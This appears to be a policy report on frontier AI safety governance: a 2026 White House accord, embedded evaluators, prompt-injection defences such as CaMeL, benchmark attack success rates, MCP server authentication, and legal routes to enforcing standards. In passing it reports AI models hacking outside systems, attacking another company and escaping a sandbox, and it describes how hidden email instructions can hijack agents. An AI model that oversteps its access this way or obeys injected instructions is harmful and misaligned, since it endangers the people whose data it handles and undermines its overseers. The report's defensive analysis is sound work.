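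### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists as SpaceX). Five of the six had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed those commitments but not the accord.

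The document has two names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name under which Trump published it. Duball and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, the signatories, the four parts of the agreement and much of the quoted wording match, so both names refer to the same document.

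The companies agreed to set up four layers of control and audit. Reuters reported that they met the administration's AI task force in early December and agreed on the first deadlines (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | First deadlines | What outsiders are likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | The plan |
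| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 | Whether a team exists |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Perhaps the auditor's name |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | Perhaps that it met |

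In the first layer, the companies made a promise that was missing in 2023, to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. None of the Accord's four layers explicitly covers the theft of model weights, although companies had scored worst on their earlier promise about it.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the six companies had already implemented several of the measures, and that the leading developers already had internal controls like those in the first layer. On this account, the Accord partly codifies existing practice. The board committee and the audit of internal controls look newer. The 2023 commitments included outside red-teaming, which looks for flaws in a model, but an auditor under the Accord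 would also examine whether the company's own monitoring works. Such an auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's test environment was online.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Pascal's argument fits the record of Responsible Care, which seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

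The December dates make the Accord more specific than the 2023 commitments, but it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for controls are due. Those standards are internal, so each company may be audited against rules it wrote itself. A company with strict rules could then fail an audit that a company with lax rules would pass. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could solve this problem if those standards are specific enough.

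### What outsiders can check

The companies have not promised to publish the auditors' findings under the Accord. Two developers have separately given outsiders more access than most auditors get.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

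In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on a subject agreed in advance and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These arrangements could avoid the main weakness of annual payment card assessments. An evaluator who works inside the company can watch a control operate from week to week. METR staff could, for example, check whether Anthropic's test environments are now isolated and report the answer publicly, even if it embarrassed Anthropic.

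How much the public learns depends on how the companies use their remaining powers. A narrow redaction might reasonably remove a password or the details of an unrepaired flaw, but the same power could remove the fact that makes a finding serious, and readers would have trouble telling the difference. A request to delay could matter a great deal if a model is due for release the following week. Assessors at OpenAI cover agreed subjects, so two assessors may both miss a problem that lies outside their subjects. As a simple safeguard, each evaluator could state how much the company removed and how long it asked the evaluator to wait.

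METR also differs from bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and whom the bank can't send away. METR can only publish its findings, and it has access because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give it. Neither company would have to renew the arrangement. METR therefore depends on the companies it evaluates, as TRUSTe and the payment card scanners did, though the problem is milder. Its reputation gives it a reason to be strict, since a lenient evaluator would soon be of little use to anyone, including the companies.

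The government may know more than it publishes. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, federal officials developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September a group of organisations asked the president to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials may need to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret, but they have less need to withhold the rules of the review. Unless the rules are published, nobody outside can tell whether a company followed them.

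### Did promises or incidents change the companies?

The promises may have led the companies to adopt new practices, or incidents and public pressure may have produced both the promises and the practices.

The security fixes of 2026 fit the second reading better. Anthropic could have searched its test records at any time, but did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had made public promises about testing three years earlier and, if the New York Times report is right, its own staff had warned it. It strengthened its monitoring after its models had attacked another company. The promise not to let models hack other systems also came after that attack.

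OpenAI and Anthropic also had financial reasons to improve their security in the autumn of 2026, whether or not they had signed anything. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

It is harder to tell whether the Accord led companies to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's access 16 days after signing the Accord, which includes a promise of independent assessment, and OpenAI followed about a month later. Such agreements probably take longer than 16 days to negotiate, so Anthropic may well have been planning its arrangement before it signed. Both companies had also disclosed serious incidents that summer, which could have prompted the decision instead.

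The two readings are also partly compatible. An incident makes a company willing to act for a while, and a public promise with a date can commit it to something specific before that willingness fades. This may be the Accord's most useful effect. After the summer's incidents the companies might have improved their monitoring anyway, but it is less clear that all six would have agreed to an independent board committee by the end of January.

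The companies' behaviour in early 2027 should help to distinguish between the explanations. Google, NVIDIA and xAI were not known to have disclosed a testing incident of this kind when they signed the Accord. If they hire auditors and form board committees that they previously lacked, while Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, do neither, the Accord probably made a difference. If Amazon and Microsoft make the same changes, customer pressure or fear of a similar incident becomes a more likely explanation. Five companies are too few to settle the question, and the comparison would work only if all five disclosed what they had in place before September 2026.

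## Do the recommended controls work on agents, and are they used?

Keeping security promises makes a company safer only if the promised controls work. In tests, the strictest deterministic designs stop nearly all prompt injections but make agents much less useful. Training has made recent models far more resistant to these attacks, though a persistent attacker still succeeds in some settings. Many deployed systems lack even older and simpler protections, such as requiring a login.

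### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design in the Frontier Model Forum's brief, is the best-studied deterministic defence against prompt injection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a task similar to asking a mail agent to find the accountant's address in the latest email and send the supplier contract there.

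1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the email, find the address, fetch the contract, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the email tells it to do.
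4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the email. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the user hasn't marked the address as trusted, it blocks the message or asks for approval.

A hidden line in the email can't add a step to the finished program, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 had this weakness, and the DeepMind researchers added the labels and the policy check to fix it. CaMeL still can't protect the wording of a message, and someone has to write and maintain the policies.

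### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. They plant hostile instructions in the data the agent reads, then count how often the agent obeys them and how often it finishes the user's task.

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but makes agents much less useful. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival defence the paper introduces, completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found much the same on a wider set of tasks, where CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and kept 31.0% of the usefulness. CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled shopping, daily errands and the code-hosting site GitHub, because the planning model couldn't work out all the steps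 in advance.

Both papers present competing defences, so the researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes one of CaMeL's designers, reports a smaller loss. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any output.

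They also switched off the policy checks, so their figures don't include any usefulness lost to step 5. That loss may be large. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning the checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company could therefore switch off the check that stops the contract from going to the attacker's address and still truthfully say it uses CaMeL.

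CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need much longer programs, because the planner has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), those programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

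The guarantee extends only as far as the labels do. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can each run CaMeL and still be unsafe as a group, because one agent may pass a stranger's text to another as part of an instruction. They closed this gap by giving agents a separate channel for data. Garby and colleagues found two other ways secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking. Engineers can fix flaws like these permanently, unlike a model's occasional mistakes, but readers can't tell whether they have from a standard that only names the design.

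*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. It recommends narrower agents instead. For example, a customer service agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and never reads the results of those actions, is immune to instructions hidden in the results. A standard could reasonably require strong guarantees for an agent like that, and only require limits on the damage a general assistant can do.

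### Trained resistance and filters

The largest published test of models' trained resistance to indirect prompt injection is a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several frontier developers and the British and American AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

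The contest was easier than a real attack in that participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a stranger emailing a company would not. It was harder in that an attack generally counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer, and participants could not follow up once the agent had replied. The researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for agents that respond only once, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

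Developers now publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines the contest results with figures from VentureBeat's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success |
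|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (best of 13) | Public contest, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (worst of 13) | Public contest, per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
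| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks from an automated attacker | 0.05% |

The two results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. In the graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A certificate stating that this model "resists prompt injection" would be accurate for a coding agent but badly misleading for one that clicks through a company's software.

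No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive, but a test of this size can't rule out a small weakness. If attacks succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, the test would still find no successful attacks about 7% of the time. Attack success rates are also hard to compare across developers, because each tests in different environments and allows a different number of attempts.

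Progress against fixed attacks has been fast. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 with no special defence, while none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. They caution that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks rather than immunity, since skilled people have successfully attacked every frontier model they have tested at scale.

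Filters do much worse when the attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences, first against a fixed attack and then against attacks that another model rewrote after seeing which ones worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another called DataFilter. PIGuard also reduced the agents' usefulness by between a quarter and a half. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

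Trained resistance is therefore worth having but isn't enough when a mistake would be serious. An attack that works once in 200 attempts would leak about five contracts for every thousand hostile emails, and email is almost free to send. A rule that holds outgoing mail to unknown addresses would stop those five leaks. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, that reaches a similar conclusion: "The model is never the control." Amazon sells many of the recommended controls, but the test results support the guidance.

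### The Model Context Protocol in practice

It is hard to see from outside whether a company has restricted its mail agent, but anyone can check whether a public tool server asks for a login. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore provides the best evidence on whether companies use the recommended controls. Anthropic, which created the protocol, handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace how its rules on access changed:

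- **November 2024:** the first version did not require authentication. The protocol began as a way to connect programs on a single computer.
- **March 2025:** authentication over the web had to use OAuth 2.1, a method that lets a user give one program limited access to an account in another without sharing the password.
- **June 2025:** a server had to check that an access pass was meant for it and not for some other service.
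- **November 2025:** a new preferred way for unfamiliar programs to identify themselves replaced automatic registration, which became a fallback.

Zhou and colleagues then searched the internet and found 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key and 30.45% used OAuth. The first figure overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. However, one was an internal customer database that a company had left open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 records.

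The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which may be better protected, so the sample was not random. About 115 of the 119 servers had flaws in automatic registration, a feature that the March 2025 rules had recommended. Developers who follow a standard early can end up building in a design that its next revision abandons.

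Access control seems to depend heavily on who hosts the server. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, examined 76 reachable servers in June 2025. On the hosting platform Smithery, 53 of 56 servers required authentication and none was open. Elsewhere, 10 of 20 required it and 7 were open. The sample is small, and careful operators may prefer Smithery. But Smithery puts the same login in front of every server it hosts, so its customers get access control without having to choose it. Smithery's position resembles that of the browser makers, except that an operator who dislikes its rules can easily host a server elsewhere.

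Sohail also points out that a login keeps out independent inspectors as well as attackers, so an automated scanner couldn't examine the tools on 63 of the 76 servers. A standard that requires authentication could also require operators to give accredited testers an account.

These surveys measure only one conventional control, the login. A similar public scan can't count how many companies sandbox their agents or limit outgoing mail. There is little reason to expect those controls to be more common than logins, which web developers have known how to build for decades.

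### Can standards keep up?

In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

| Step in writing or revising a standard | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over that period |
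|---|---|---|
| SAFE: from OpenAI's July disclosure to a first proposal | 2 weeks | About 9% |
| MCP: average gap between the four versions above | 4.2 months | 2.2 times |
| NIST: from its request for advice on agents to a draft list of attacks | 10 months | About 7 times |
| PCI DSS version 4: from replacing the old version to enforcing most new rules | 12 months | About 10 times |

MCP's editors nearly kept pace with the doubling, but early versions of the protocol had gaps they had to fix later. NIST's list is still a draft. Payment card merchants needed the extra year to change their systems, and companies with thousands of agents may need as long.

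AI models' hacking ability has also grown quickly. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December 1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run (UK AI Security Institute, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A well-run company would be harder to break into, because the test had no active defenders, the models' own safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start.

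Faster progress makes only some parts of a standard obsolete. A list of known attacks or a pass mark for a filter can go out of date within months. But a rule that an agent may send mail only to approved addresses is just as useful when the model becomes ten times more capable, as long as the model can't bypass the software that enforces the rule. The institute's result matters most here, because a model that can break into a hardened network may also be able to escape a sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July. A standard could therefore keep its basic limits unchanged for years while requiring companies to retest the software that enforces them with each new generation of models.

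Attacks on ordinary companies have so far been more conventional. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said in November that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that existing good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

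This is a strong argument for putting old controls ahead of new standards, at least for now. The centre can only report attacks that somebody noticed, and it was describing criminals who use agents, not prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a company's own agent. But many measures, such as installing updates promptly and limiting what each account can access, help against both. Only about a quarter of British businesses report having all five groups of Cyber Essentials controls, so a standard that got the rest to adopt them might prevent more harm this year than a perfect defence against prompt injection.

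### What a convincing test would measure

Comparing attack success rates on companies' agents before and after they adopt a standard could easily mislead, because the companies may change models at the same time. If a company moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 in the month it adopted the standard, its attack success rate on the multi-agent benchmark might fall from 36% to zero even if the standard had no effect. Testers would need to run both the old and new models under both the old and new controls, and compare adopters with similar companies that adopt later.

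For each company, the test would measure several things:

- **Use of the controls.** Testers would count the agents that actually have narrow permissions and limits on outgoing connections, not just the companies with a policy requiring them.
- **Attack success.** Attackers would know which defences the agent has and would use new attacks each time. Testers would report the rate after one attempt and after many.
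- **Damage.** A hijacked agent that marks an email as read does less harm than one that sends out a contract.
- **Usefulness.** Testers would record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it interrupts the user for approval. Otherwise a company could pass by switching off most of what the agent does.
- **Consistency.** Testers would repeat identical requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from average performance.

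Test results depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of attacks. With no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases when the user fully specified the task, and in 87.5% when the user left the agent to follow instructions in a document. A company that tested only precise requests would underestimate its risk if its staff usually give the agent open-ended ones, such as "deal with my inbox".

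A frontier developer could afford such a test, but a small firm perhaps could not. Reliably detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 independent attempts under each set of conditions. Gray Swan's contest could supply some of these attempts. It has run six times, most recently in August, and a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use is under way, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If Gray Swan and its sponsors recorded which standards each agent followed, the results could show whether following the standards made any difference.

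## How does a voluntary standard become a legal duty or a legal defence?

A consortium's standard is not legally binding by itself, but legislatures, courts, government buyers and insurers can attach legal consequences to it. Some make following the standard a duty, while others let a company cite it as a defence. The strongest form of defence is a safe harbour, a legal rule under which a company that follows a named standard is protected from liability or presumed to comply with the law.

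Suppose a retailer's email agent acts on a hidden instruction in a stranger's email and sends 50,000 customer records to an outside address. The retailer had followed a consortium guideline that recommended filters, logs and a model trained to resist such attacks. The guideline did not mention holding emails to unknown addresses for approval, although the retailer's email software offered that setting. Whether following the guideline protects the retailer depends on which law applies.

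### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Paragraph (a)(1) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

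The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) therefore requires a developer to describe its approach to voluntary standards, but not to adopt them. A developer could apparently meet this requirement by explaining that it had read the Frontier Model Forum's brief and adopted none of it. But a developer that writes a practice into its framework has to follow it. Each failure to comply with the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

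This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The Attorney General could check whether a company had kept a promise to disconnect every hacking test from the internet, but could hardly prove that it had failed to "draw on best practices where appropriate".

New York's equivalent, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same standards and practices. The governor signed a stricter version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes.

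| | SB 53 | RAISE, as first signed | RAISE, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

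The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had presented the first version as the better model in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It also wanted federal agencies to be able to turn industry best practices into formal standards and hold companies to them. Neither state does this, but New York comes closer because a new office in its financial regulator can make rules, possibly including further publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use that power to ask each developer which parts of the Forum's brief it follows.

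Both legislatures acknowledge in their findings that such frameworks were already an industry best practice among major developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise concludes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. But the law, unlike a consortium, can stop a developer from dropping its framework when it becomes inconvenient.

A voluntary government text can also become binding. Either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but violates state law if it falls short. The law firm Davis Polk noted after the New York amendments that no suitable federal standard existed. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting, but would qualify only if they matched the states' requirements.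 SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's reporting scheme, could not qualify because it isn't a federal document.

Federal action does not seem to have displaced either law so far. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) considers these two prime targets. But an order can't repeal a state statute, so displacing either law would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models.

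Neither state law would help the retailer's customers. The retailer is not a frontier developer. The company that trained its model may be one, but the laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A leak of 50,000 customer records would normally fall far below those thresholds.

Private groups are also suing the developers themselves under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites this year's incidents in which agents got into outside systems. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, but that rule may not stop the plaintiffs because they are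 seeking a court order instead. They will have to show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for advocacy groups.

### Presumptions under the EU AI Act

The European Union gives some standards a stronger legal effect. Under Article 40 of its AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. The European Commission requests these standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Experts from national standards organisations, many of whom work for companies, draft them. The presumption begins only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

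The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the drafting has taken much longer. In November 2025, largely because the standards weren't ready, it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many uses.

Frontier developers use the general-purpose AI code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, about 1,000 participants commented on drafts, and the final text came out in July 2025. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. This is weaker than a presumption, but signatories don't have to devise their own proof. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

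The code matters more now than when the companies signed it, because on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code will probably remain the main way to show compliance for some time, because the Commission's original standards request to CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

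Following its guideline would not give the retailer a presumption of compliance, because the guideline is neither a harmonised standard nor the official code. Its mail agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act anyway. If the customers were in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would be more relevant. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Leaving a cheap approval setting switched off would count against the retailer. Following a code of conduct that regulators have approved is only one element in proving compliance, so following an ordinary consortium guideline would carry less weight.

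### Negligence and The T.J. Hooper

In the United States, the customers could sue the retailer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts treat an industry's usual practice, which lawyers call custom, as evidence of what is reasonable. Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out negligence. Departing from custom is evidence of negligence but does not prove it.

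The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. The trial judge thought that carrying a radio was almost universal practice, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, found that only one line had equipped its tugs with them. He still held the tugs' owners liable, because reliable radios were cheap and available and a whole industry could be too slow to adopt them. An industry, he wrote, "never may set its own tests". Strictly, the court ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, but later courts have applied the reasoning to negligence generally.

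Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the earlier invented example, the $4 million control prevented $6 million in expected losses a year, so by Hand's reasoning a company that went without it would be negligent, even if all its competitors also went without it. The formula includes everyone's losses, even those the company leaves out of its own budget.

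It would help the retailer to show the jury that it had followed specialists' advice. Davis Polk advises AI developers to use industry standards partly to make their conduct easier to defend. The customers would answer that the retailer's software already had the approval setting and that other shops used it. If they could prove this, the guideline's failure to mention the setting would be no more of an excuse than the other tugs' lack of radios. The retailer would have a better case if the setting were new, expensive or likely to stop the agent doing useful work.

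A guideline can also hurt a company that ignores it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief doesn't require anything, but it records that "some developers" use particular controls. After June 2026, a company that skipped one of those controls would struggle to convince a court that the control was unknown. A standard that only describes practice can therefore raise what courts expect, even if that wasn't the intent.

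Negligence law is weaker in practice than Hand's formula suggests. People whose records leak often can't prove that the leak caused a particular loss, and many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm. The retailer might settle cheaply or win without the court considering whether the guideline was good enough.

### What a safe harbour changes

Some states have limited courts' freedom to decide for themselves whether a standard is adequate. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against negligence and similar claims over a data breach if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the statute. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 family. PCI DSS counts only in combination with another listed framework. After a framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

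The retailer's guideline is not on Ohio's list. But if the retailer also conformed to NIST's framework, which is broad and leaves many choices to the company, it might defeat the customers' claims even though it never switched on the approval setting. The court would ask whether the retailer had reasonably conformed to the framework, not whether the missing control was worth its cost.

### Purchasing, insurance and stock exchange rules

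Contracts can make a standard binding without a new law. A standard clause in US defence contracts (DFARS 252.204-7012) requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which is a much stronger incentive to be honest than the risk of losing a certificate. If the retailer sold to a government agency whose contract named only the consortium guideline, it would have met that clause despite the leak. The agency would need a broader clause on protecting data to recover anything.

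Insurers ask about security controls on their application forms, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on its servers, and the company agreed to give up the policy. A retailer that had described its controls accurately would probably keep its cover. However, its insurer might require the approval setting at the next renewal, and that requirement could fill the gap in the guideline sooner than the consortium or a legislature would.

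Stock exchanges can impose rules on the companies they list. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is a US exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), published on December 1, its proposals would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. Section 19(b)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act and its Rule 19b-4 require an exchange to file a proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission. SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) shows that the LTSE used the same procedure for its rule that listed companies publish long-term policies.

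An annual examination with a public report would go further than either SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. Its value would depend largely on what the examiner checks the company against. LTSE's *Listing Standards* describes the exchange's existing principles as a framework within which companies build policies "that reflect who you are". If the AI rules work the same way, an examiner might confirm that the retailer had followed its own policy, including the guideline's omission. The examiner could also judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which would be much more useful.

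A company that dislikes the rules proposed for the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead, so the rules would affect few frontier developers unless a larger exchange copied them. Opponents could also challenge them in court. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's rules on disclosing board diversity, finding that the rules had too little to do with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. AI safety may be more closely connected to protecting investors, but the LTSE would have to make that argument.

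### When recognition helps and when it sets a weak minimum

Legal recognition gives a standard force when its requirements are specific enough to violate and someone can punish violations. The Forum's brief is too vague to meet the first condition. If a state made it a safe harbour, almost any company could say it complied, and the law would mostly protect companies from their customers' legal claims. A short list of testable controls would be much better suited to legal recognition, even if it covered less.

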